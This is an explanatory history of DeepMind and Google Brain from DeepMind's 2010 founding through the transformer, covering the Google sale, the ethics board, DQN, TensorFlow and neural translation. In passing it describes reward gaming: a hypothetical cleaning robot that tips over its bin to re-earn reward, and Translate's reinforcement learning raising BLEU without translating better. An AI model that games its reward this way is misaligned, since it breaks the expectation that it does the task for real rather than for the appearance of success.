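# DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories, from the 2014 acquisition to Google DeepMind

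## The companies, the people and the basic ideas

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, the listed American company that owns Google. It has its headquarters in London, employed about 6,000 people in 2025, and builds Gemini, the family of AI models that Google puts into its search engine, its office software and a chatbot app. Alphabet formed the laboratory in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research team that Google had started in 2011.

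DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. They also thought such a system could be dangerous. When they sold the company to Google, they reportedly attached conditions, including limits on military use and a board to oversee ethics and safety.

Google earned 89% of its revenue from advertisers in 2014, the year it bought DeepMind, according to its annual report. The share has fallen since, but online advertising still brought in more than 70% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2025, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, the yearly report it files with the US securities regulator. DeepMind feared its own technology and set conditions when it sold itself to Google, and almost thirteen years of record are now available for judging how much those conditions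 mattered. Judging them means asking who could enforce each promise and what happened once it became difficult to keep.

| Date | Event | Where the laboratories stood afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London | DeepMind is independent |
| 2011 | Google Brain starts | Google Brain is a team inside Google |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Google owns both |
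| 2015 | Alphabet replaces Google as the listed company | Google Brain stays inside Google; DeepMind comes to sit beside Google, under Alphabet |
| April 2023 | DeepMind and Google Brain merge | Google DeepMind is the single main AI laboratory |
| August 2026 | Hassabis hands over daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu | Google DeepMind's head reports to the chief executive of Google and Alphabet |

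DeepMind already used the name Google DeepMind for about two years after the 2014 sale, so a 2015 scientific paper under that name comes from the London laboratory alone.

### Alphabet and its bets

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998. In August 2015, a year and a half after Google bought DeepMind, they announced a new parent company, Alphabet, which replaced Google on the stock exchange on 2 October. Each Google share became one Alphabet share with the same rights. Page became Alphabet's chief executive and Brin its president. Sundar Pichai, who had run products and engineering for Google's internet businesses since October 2014, became chief executive of Google. He later took over Alphabet too and still runs both.

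In the letter that introduced Alphabet, Page described it as mostly a collection of companies, of which Google was the largest. Google kept the internet products, including YouTube, while businesses "pretty far afield" of those products became separate companies within Alphabet. Page's examples were Calico, which works on longevity, and a life sciences group that was developing a contact lens to measure glucose. Alphabet also included X, a laboratory for new ventures such as drone delivery.

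Page promised each company independence under its own chief executive. He also wrote that Alphabet would allocate capital "rigorously", make sure that each business had a great chief executive, and set that person's pay. Chief executives were therefore free to manage their companies but depended on Alphabet for their funding and their appointment. The dependence on funding matters for a research laboratory, which may have little to sell for years.

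In *Getting ready for segment reporting*, Alphabet told investors that its accounts would divide its businesses into two groups, Google and "Other Bets". For 2015, it reported revenue of $74.5 billion for Google and $0.4 billion for Other Bets. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* now lists the driverless taxi company Waymo, the health company Verily, Calico, X and two investment funds among the Other Bets.

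In its report for 2025, Alphabet described the Other Bets as independent companies, some of which have boards with independent members and outside investors. So Alphabet has been willing to let outsiders help govern companies it owns. Whether outside directors could overrule Alphabet depends on how many seats and votes they have. Control of Alphabet itself was never much in doubt, since Page and Brin still held about 52.7% of shareholder votes at the end of 2025.

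Page's letter did not mention DeepMind, but Alphabet's accounts later placed it among the Other Bets, where it stayed until the end of 2022. From the first quarter of 2023, Alphabet counted DeepMind as a central corporate cost. Alphabet's *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023) attributed the change to DeepMind's growing collaboration with Google's consumer products, its cloud business and the other bets. The company had announced the change with its results for the fourth quarter of 2022, before it made the merger with Google Brain public on 20 April 2023.

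The accounting change suggests that Alphabet had stopped seeing DeepMind as a separate venture before the merger made that official, though it does not establish who controlled the laboratory. It also made the laboratory's cost harder to identify, because the same line, which Alphabet now labels "Alphabet-level activities", combines the cost of developing general AI models with philanthropy, some legal fines and a share of the cost of the finance and personnel departments.

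### The laboratories and the people who ran them

Hassabis and Legg met at University College London, in a unit for computational neuroscience, the mathematical study of how brains work. They founded DeepMind with Suleyman in November 2010, and Hassabis led it from then on. Suleyman announced in December 2019 that he was leaving for a policy job at Google.

Google Brain began as a project within a company that already had data centres and billions of users. Jeff Dean, a Google engineer who had helped build the early search infrastructure, started it with his colleague Greg Corrado and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng. The team became part of Google Research, the company's wider computer science division. Alphabet therefore had two large, separately managed AI laboratories for about eight years.

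Pichai and Hassabis ended that arrangement in April 2023. They merged the Brain team with DeepMind and left the rest of Google Research in place, as they explained in *Google DeepMind*. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory. Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reporting to Pichai. Google Research continued to work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health and climate under James Manyika.

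Some teams in Google Research were still building AI models after this. In April 2024, Pichai moved them to Google DeepMind so that the work needing the most computing power would happen in one place. Google DeepMind has built all of Google's main models since then. Google Research's Responsible AI teams moved too, to be closer to the models, as Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future*. Google Research kept its work on computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science.

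The most recent leadership change came in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company among the Other Bets. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind, with the title of senior vice president. He had been at DeepMind for 13 years, had started its deep learning team and had led work on DQN, a game-playing system, and WaveNet, which generates speech. Dean left after 27 years at Google to start an independent company with another veteran engineer, Sanjay Ghemawat. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) described these changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* and presented Hassabis's move as a way to free him for larger questions about AGI. The *Fortune* journalist Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the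 move followed a run of model delays and prominent departures.

In the same announcement, Hassabis called the laboratory "the AI engine room of Google". The accounts still place it at the level of Alphabet, above Google. The distinction probably matters less than it once did, because Pichai runs both companies.

### The technical terms

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. To read a photograph of a handwritten digit, for example, it takes in the brightness of each pixel and produces ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Between the input and the output are layers of small units, which are nearly useless alone but can read handwriting when millions are combined. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights (or parameters), and adds up the results. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.1 and weights of 2 and −3, a unit gets 1.6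 − 0.3 = 1.3. Usually the unit then applies another simple step, such as replacing any negative result with zero, before passing the result to the next layer.

The weights start out random, so the network may give its highest score to 1 when shown a 7. Training corrects the weights automatically. A program measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced it, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. The weight of 2 might become 2.01. After many thousands of pictures, the scores are mostly right. Engineers can then inspect every weight, but they can't tell from the numbers alone what the network has learned, and a good deal of safety research starts from that difficulty.

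All this arithmetic has to happen somewhere. Compute is the usual word for the amount of it, and for the chips that carry it out. A common rule of thumb for models trained on text is six operations per weight for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A small model with a billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens, would need

6 × 1,000,000,000 × 20,000,000,000 = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

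A chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 14 days to do this. The leading models are far larger, and few organisations can pay for them. This expense was one of DeepMind's reasons for wanting a rich owner. The issue came up again in a 2023 message, in which Hassabis described the merger as a way to bring the researchers together with Google's computing power (Google DeepMind, 2023).

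Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more reward. In the video game Breakout, the reward can be the score. A program that begins by moving the paddle at random will gradually learn to return the ball, because doing so breaks bricks and earns points. But the reward may fail to capture what the designers wanted. A cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin, for example, could collect more reward by tipping the bin over and putting the same rubbish back.

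A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and "Paris" should get most of the total probability. The chosen token is added to the text and the model runs again to predict the next one, a process that can produce whole pages. Further training, often by reinforcement learning, turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions. The assistant can also take actions by writing a search query or a line of code, which other software runs before feeding back the result. Most modern language models, including Gemini, use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

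AGI is the least precise of these terms. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, could only play Go. An AGI could learn Go, then draft a contract, then find the fault in a piece of software. But there is no agreed test for AGI, and people can disagree about which tasks count towards "most intellectual tasks" and how good the people in the comparison should be. The worry is that someone could use a system that capable to do great harm. It could also do harm without anyone directing it to, if training had given it aims that its makers did not intend, as with the robot and the bin. Hassabis told employees in August 2026 that AGI felt "close at hand".

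## DeepMind's founding and its sale to Google, 2010 to 2015

### The case for building AGI

Talk of machines cleverer than people was "almost taboo" among AI researchers when Legg (2008) argued in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that the subject deserved serious study. Hassabis had come to the same ambition through neuroscience and games.

In August 2010, Hassabis argued for his approach to AI at the Singularity Summit, a conference near San Francisco for people who expected AI to overtake human intelligence. The journalist Hodson describes the talk in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the Economist's magazine 1843. Some researchers had tried to write down the rules of thought, but Hassabis believed these were too subtle to write down. Others were copying the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to studying Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors.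 He wanted to work at a level between the two and borrow the brain's general methods. For example, recent studies of memory suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them, and he thought an AI system should do something similar.

Such a system would learn by playing games. Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age at 13, and later programmed the hit video game Theme Park and ran his own studio. A game is sealed off from the outside world and runs faster than real life, so a program can practise thousands of times at little expense. Games also have scores. Most real tasks don't, which Hodson raises as a problem for the whole approach. Some of the neuroscience was shaky too, and in 2018 a team of Australian researchers questioned the findings of Hassabis's PhD.

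Legg started from the physical limits of the brain. A nerve fibre carries signals at up to 75 metres a second, while a wire on a 2008 microchip carried them about 4 million times faster. The brain runs on 25 watts, and a large supercomputer could use 10 megawatts. Legg argued that if the brain is a machine, it is very unlikely to be the most intelligent one possible.

That didn't show how to build a better one. Legg considered scaling down mathematical theories of intelligence, simulating the brain's cortex and evolving programs artificially. He admitted he couldn't say how likely any of these was to work, and claimed only that it wasn't obvious they would all fail. Since a machine cleverer than its designers might design something cleverer still, even a small chance of success justified preparing early.

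I think this is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't show that anyone should build the machine.

The founders' answer was that people who understood the technology's risks were the best ones to build it, according to the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Suleyman told the reporters that the goal was to "mitigate the downsides" of the technology without pausing it.

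### A measure of general intelligence

Anyone trying to build general intelligence needs some way to tell whether they are getting closer. Legg and his PhD supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

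- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe, with total reward capped at 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
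- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. If an agent expects a reward of 0.8 in an environment with a 3-bit program and 0.5 in one with a 10-bit program, the first adds 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 to its score and the second adds 0.5 × 1/1,024, or about 0.0005. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others.

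There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should guess 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing agents across many environments but rejects this reason for the weights. With these weights, an agent could get most of its score from tiny puzzles and still be poor at the complicated tasks people care about.

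Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can calculate K. Running every program, shortest first, until one produces the right description doesn't work, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can tell those from slow ones. Researchers may find progressively shorter programs that produce the description, but they can't be sure they have found the shortest, because a shorter one might still be running.

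Legg kept working on the problem at DeepMind. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test. They argued that without a precise definition, the field had no reliable way to measure its progress.

### The first investors

Concern about AI helped connect the founders. In his thesis, Legg had praised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American organisation devoted to making powerful AI safe, and its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. By the time DeepMind was looking for money, all three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, according to Metz and colleagues, and he introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel.

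Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million of the roughly £2 million that Hodson says DeepMind raised. Hassabis had prepared for a year and started the conversation with Thiel through their shared interest in chess. Thiel had said in a 2009 talk that his biggest fear, unlike Yudkowsky's, was that the leap in machine intelligence would take too long to arrive.

Elon Musk invested for nearly the opposite reason. About two years later, over lunch at his rocket company SpaceX, Musk said that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if disaster struck Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk then put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor its work, according to *The control key* (2023). The business database LittleSis also lists Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype and a prominent funder of work on AI risk, among the owners. The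 size of his investment is unclear.

### How a program learned Atari games

DeepMind's first widely noticed result was a program that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a console popular in the 1980s. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave the program the screen image, the changes in score, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible moves, but no information about the rules. As in the Legg–Hutter measure, an agent acts and an environment returns observations and rewards.

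Learning which moves are good is difficult because a move may not bring a reward until much later. The program used an existing method called Q-learning, which estimates a number, Q, for each possible move. Q is the total reward the program can expect if it makes that move and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. A move's Q should therefore equal its immediate reward plus the discounted Q of the best next move. When the two differ, the program adjusts its estimate.

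Suppose that in Breakout the program values moving left at 2.0. It moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and it receives a reward of 1. On the new screen, its highest estimate for any move is 1.5. If later rewards count for 0.9 of their value at each step, the new target for moving left is

1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35.

The old estimate was 0.35 too low. One bounce is weak evidence, so the program corrects only part of the error, say a tenth:

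2.0 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 2.035.

Over many updates, the value of breaking a brick spreads back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

A table with a separate entry for every possible screen would be far too big, so DeepMind had a neural network produce the estimates. Each update changes the network's weights to bring its estimate closer to the target. The full procedure, which DeepMind named the deep Q-network or DQN, goes as follows:

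1. The program shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four frames, which shows how things are moving.
2. A convolutional network processes the stack. Its early layers apply small filters across the whole picture, so that they can detect a ball, for example, wherever it appears.
3. The network outputs one estimate for each available move, of which there are between 4 and 18.
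4. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate. Sometimes it moves at random, to discover options it would otherwise miss. It starts out entirely random, and the share falls to one move in ten over the first million frames.
5. It stores what happened in a replay memory, which holds the most recent million frames.
6. It draws 32 stored experiences at random and updates the network on them.

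The replay memory dealt with a known weakness of Q-learning, which could become unstable when combined with neural networks. Successive frames are nearly identical, and the program's actions determine which frames it receives next. If it mostly moves left, most of its new training data will come from the left of the screen, which can reinforce the tendency. Training on randomly chosen past experiences breaks up these patterns. The technique resembles the replay during sleep that Hassabis had described in 2010, but Mnih and colleagues credit it to a 1993 report on robot learning, so it is hard to say how much neuroscience contributed.

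DeepMind trained a separate network for each of seven games, with the same design and settings except for one change in Space Invaders. The program normally chose a move on every fourth frame, but at that rate the game's blinking lasers were invisible, so the researchers changed it to every third.

| Game | Random moves | DeepMind's program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
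| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

The program's scores are averages, and the expert's are medians after about two hours of play on each game. The program outscored the expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. At Seaquest, it scored about 6% of the expert's total. Mnih and colleagues attributed its worst results to games that need a long-term strategy.

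The method was impressive because it worked on seven Atari games without anyone adapting it to their rules. That is some evidence for a general way of learning, though each trained network could play only the game it was trained on. Hodson points out that the Breakout program would have failed if someone had moved the paddle even slightly higher. Progress on the remaining Atari games took years, and *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

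### The sale to Google

Metz and colleagues report that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, saw a demonstration of the Atari program and wanted to buy the company. Musk had also told Page about DeepMind, a few weeks after his conversation with Hassabis. Musk, an investor who wanted to keep watch over DeepMind, may therefore have helped it find its buyer.

Hassabis had always told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he saw as the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But large companies had begun to pay huge sums for AI researchers. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students auctioned their services. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis decided he had no choice but to sell. Hodson disagrees, reporting that DeepMind had plenty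 of cash and a plan to fund its research by making games. Perhaps DeepMind could have survived alone but could not have matched Google's salaries and computing power.

Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered the founders more money but refused their conditions on how the buyer could use the technology. If that account is right, the founders gave up money to get those conditions, which is good evidence that they took the conditions seriously. But they also had other reasons to prefer Google, including its computing power.

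The sale became public in January 2014. Hodson puts the price at $600 million, and Metz and colleagues say Google offered $650 million. A 2017 Guardian article, reposted as *Deep Mind* (2018), gives a reported £400 million, worth roughly $660 million at the time of the sale.

### The conditions and the ethics board

Metz and colleagues describe two conditions. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Some other accounts add a ban on surveillance. Whether Google's later defence contracts broke the military condition depends on its wording, and neither company has published the agreement.

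The public first learned of the board from a leak to the news site The Information, and senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed. Hassabis discussed it in 2014, while he was setting it up. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he said in an interview quoted by 9to5Google, though he thought the company was on the first rungs of the ladder.

The board's legal powers are much less certain. Hodson reports that DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It reportedly gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, and a separate arrangement reportedly stopped Google from taking over the laboratory's intellectual property on its own. This description of the contract comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. Even if that person was right, nobody outside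 knows how the contract defined AGI, who would decide that DeepMind had built it, or how the board would vote. Those details would determine whether the board could stop Google. A board with power only over AGI would also have had little authority over the less capable systems DeepMind was building in the meantime.

It is also unclear how independent the board was. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it. That would have helped DeepMind resist Google but left the founders overseeing their own work.

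Outsiders could only speculate about Google's ethics board. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, the ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014) noted that Google had just bought seven robotics companies, including one with US military contracts, and asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board.

The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Page attended. They had quarrelled that summer over whether AI would destroy humanity, and Page had called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life. Musk, who no longer had a stake in DeepMind, sat in on the discussion of its work and within months helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory.

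No later meeting of this board is publicly known. In January 2017, the Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to name the members or describe their discussions. The names were still secret when Hodson wrote in 2019. By then, the founders had spent years seeking a different legal structure for DeepMind. The company told Hodson that ethics oversight had been "a priority for us from the earliest days" but would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

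## Google Brain and the transformer, 2011 to 2019

DeepMind's founders could set terms because Google wanted to buy their company. Google Brain's founders already worked for Google, so no comparable deal shaped their laboratory. It grew by being useful to the rest of Google, and in 2017 its researchers helped invent the transformer.

### A part-time project at Google X

In early 2011, Andrew Ng was advising Google and had recently helped set up Project Marvin, a neural network experiment named after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and funded by Google's X laboratory. According to *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a New York Times Magazine article (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), Ng told Jeff Dean about the project when they met in an office kitchen. Dean had worked on a primitive neural network as a student in 1990. He gave the project his "20 percent" time, the share of working hours that Google expected employees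 to spend outside their main job, and suggested adding Greg Corrado, who had a background in neuroscience. Ng's student Quoc Le became the first intern. Engineers soon began calling the project Google Brain.

Many of the team's ideas dated from the 1980s and 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton told Lewis-Kraus that researchers had lacked the computing power and data to make them work, and Google had plenty of both. Within about a year, Brain had replaced part of Google's speech recognition system with a neural network, which improved its quality more than any change in the previous 20 years. The team still had fewer than ten people when it moved from X into Google's main research organisation. Ng left in the second year and later ran AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. Hinton joined for a summer, officially as an intern, some months before the auction in which Google outbid DeepMind for him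 and his students.

### The cat experiment

Brain became famous for a network that learned to respond to cats. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained the network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network compressed each picture into fewer numbers and then rebuilt it from them. The difference between the original and the copy served as the error, so nobody had to label the pictures. The network had a billion weights, when other large networks had around 10 million, and training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

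The researchers then used labelled test pictures to check how well each unit's output separated faces from everything else. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "not a face". The best unit for cats scored 74.8%, against the same 64.8% baseline. When the researchers removed pictures with detectable faces from the training set, the best face unit fell to 72.5%, which showed that the network had learned from the faces in the videos.

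In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) wrote that the network had "discovered" what a cat looked like. That fairly describes the training, but the researchers needed labelled pictures to find the cat unit, which was wrong about a quarter of the time.

The more useful result came from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures in 22,000 categories. After further training on labelled pictures, the network named the right category 15.8% of the time, compared with a previous best of 9.3%. The same network scored 13.6% without any of the unlabelled training, so that training accounted for only about a third of the improvement. Much of the rest presumably came from the network's size, so the experiment was better evidence for building big networks than for doing without labels.

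### Tools for the whole company

To train the cat network, the team wrote DistBelief, a software system that split each copy of the network across 169 machines and ran five copies at once on different pictures. Each copy fetched the latest weights from central servers, calculated corrections and sent them back without waiting for the other copies, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy.

Other teams could use DistBelief for their own networks, which did much to spread Brain's influence. Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) report in *TensorFlow* that by November 2015 more than 50 teams at Google and other Alphabet companies had used it in products including Search, advertising, speech recognition, Maps, Translate and YouTube. It improved speech recognition in the Google app by 25%, according to Google's blog post *TensorFlow* (2015). The head of X once said that Brain had paid for all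 of X.

TensorFlow replaced DistBelief. A programmer describes a network as a chain of calculations, and TensorFlow works out how each weight affects the error and divides the work among the available chips. The same program can run on a phone or on hundreds of machines, so Google did not have to maintain separate systems for training and for products. An image recognition network trained six times faster after the team moved it from DistBelief to TensorFlow.

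Google released TensorFlow in November 2015 for anyone to use and modify. According to Google's review of Brain's work in 2016, more than 570 people contributed code that year, and TensorFlow became the most popular machine learning project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Brain's ambitions overlapped with DeepMind's. Its members told Lewis-Kraus that a machine able to translate fluently would be on its way to becoming a generally intelligent assistant. But DeepMind pursued general intelligence through games, where success earned Google nothing directly, while Brain worked on problems that Google's users already had. Mike Schuster, who led Brain's work on translation, said that "launching is more important than publishing."

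### Google Translate changes over

Google Translate had 500 million monthly users in 2016. Its software split a sentence into phrases, looked each one up in a huge statistical table and joined the results, without carrying context from one phrase to the next. Le had shown in 2014 that a neural network could translate whole sentences, but his version worked badly on sentences longer than about seven words.

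Dean and Corrado proposed replacing Google Translate's old system in early 2016. Macduff Hughes, who ran Translate, guessed that it would take three years. A month later, a test on English to French raised the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, by seven points. This was more than double what Hughes's team had gained in four years, and he stopped all work on the old system. The new system was still too slow, taking ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence, and became practical only on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks. Google moved Chinese-to-English translation to the new system in September 2016 and eight languages in November. The November launch came nine months after Dean's proposal, or 13.5 months after engineers began the project, according to a talk at the translation workshop IWSLT.

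In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences per language pair, taken from Wikipedia and news sites, on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Translation | Old system | Neural system | Human translators | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% |
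| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% |

Google described the neural system's improvement as a 60% reduction in errors, and Scientific American repeated the figure. The figure measures how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the neural system closed, not how many fewer mistakes it made. For Chinese to English, it closed 0.569 of the 0.942 points, or 60%. The improvement was large, but the test used single, fairly simple sentences. Schuster was annoyed by a headline calling the results indistinguishable from human work. His own summary was "much better than it was before, but not as good as humans".

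Wu and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to raise the BLEU score directly. In an English-to-French test, the score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating slipped from 4.46 to 4.44. The system had learned to earn more reward without translating noticeably better. Google left reinforcement learning out of the system it tested for Translate.

### How the transformer works

The new Translate used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Because they must finish each word before starting the next, they make poor use of modern chips, which get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once. Information from the start of a long sentence can also be lost over the many updates that follow.

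Google Translate's network already used attention, a component that let it look back at any word of the original sentence. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent part and built a network around attention. Jakob Uszkoreit of Google Research had proposed the idea. The eight authors came from Brain, the rest of Google Research and the University of Toronto.

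The network represents each word (or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, 512 of them in the standard version. It multiplies that list by three sets of learned weights to make three shorter lists:

- The **query** is for finding other words that matter to this one.
- The **key** is for matching this word against other words' queries.
- The **value** holds the information that this word can pass on.

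Attention then combines them:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, with one row per word. QKᵀ multiplies the matching numbers in every query and key and adds up the results, which gives one score for each pair of words. d_k is how many numbers each key contains. Softmax turns the scores for each word into positive weights that add up to 1.

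Take the three words "river bank flooded". The network needs to update "bank" so that it means the edge of a river and not a place to keep money. Suppose the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 0). Its score against the key for "river", (2, 1, 0, 0), is

2×2 + 0×1 + 1×0 + 0×0 = 4.

Each key has four numbers, so the network divides the scores by √4 = 2.

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
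|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (4, 4) |
| flooded | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (6, 0) |

To get the weights, softmax raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each scaled score. That gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. The output for "bank" is the weighted average of the values:

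0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (4, 4) + 0.090 × (6, 0) = (8.17, 0.98).

If the first number stood for water and the second for money, "bank" would have gone from an equal mix of the two to mostly water. In a real network, the numbers rarely have such clear meanings, and training determines all the weights that produce them.

Long lists tend to produce large scores, so the transformer divides each score by √d_k. Otherwise, softmax would give almost all the weight to one word, and small changes to the network would barely affect the result, which would make training difficult.

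A full transformer runs eight of these calculations side by side in each attention layer, with separate weights, so one can track grammar, for example, while another links a pronoun to its noun. Using only one lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 points in the researchers' tests. A small ordinary network then processes each word separately, and these steps repeat six times for the original sentence and six for the translation. Attention alone ignores word order, so the transformer adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

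An attention layer computes its output for each word without needing its outputs for the others, so a chip can process the whole sentence at once. A recurrent layer needs at least 50 consecutive steps for a sentence of 50 words. During training, the transformer can also predict every word of a translation at once, because the correct translation is already in the training data. The network sets the scores for later words to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero, so that it cannot copy the answer. When it translates a new sentence, it still has to produce one word at a time.

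The drawback is that every word meets every other word. Fifty words need 2,500 comparisons in each calculation, and 5,000 words need 25 million.

### What it scored and what it cost

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on standard collections of English, German and French sentences. The numbers below are their estimates of the arithmetic needed for training.

| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Training operations |
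|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 neural system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ (German), 1.4 × 10²⁰ (French) |
| Eight copies of that system combined | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ (German), 1.1 × 10²¹ (French) |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics chips, while Google's 2016 system had needed about six days on 96 older ones for English to French. In translation into German, even the small transformer beat every earlier system, after 12 hours of training. The French result was less decisive, because the small transformer lost to the 2016 system and the paper gives the large one's score as 41.8 in two places and 41.0 in another. The lower score would still beat any earlier single network, but not the combination of eight networks.

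The lower cost of training mattered more in the long run than the gain of two BLEU points, because the same budget could now pay for a much larger network. The researchers also published their code, so competitors could use the transformer as freely as Google could. Google built the language models BERT and T5 on the transformer within about two years, and all eight authors eventually left the company.

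### Two laboratories, one owner

DeepMind had been working on the same bottleneck. In 2016, a team including its researcher Koray Kavukcuoglu published ByteNet, a translation network that also avoided recurrence. It used the kind of filters that DeepMind's Atari program had applied to the screen, and scored 23.75 on English to German. Vaswani and colleagues compared their network with ByteNet and thanked its lead author, Nal Kalchbrenner, for his comments. Alphabet was paying for two attempts at the same problem, but researchers at the two laboratories read and helped with each other's work.

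Abadi and colleagues list two subjects central to DeepMind, reinforcement learning and choosing moves in Go, among the research uses of Google Brain's DistBelief system.

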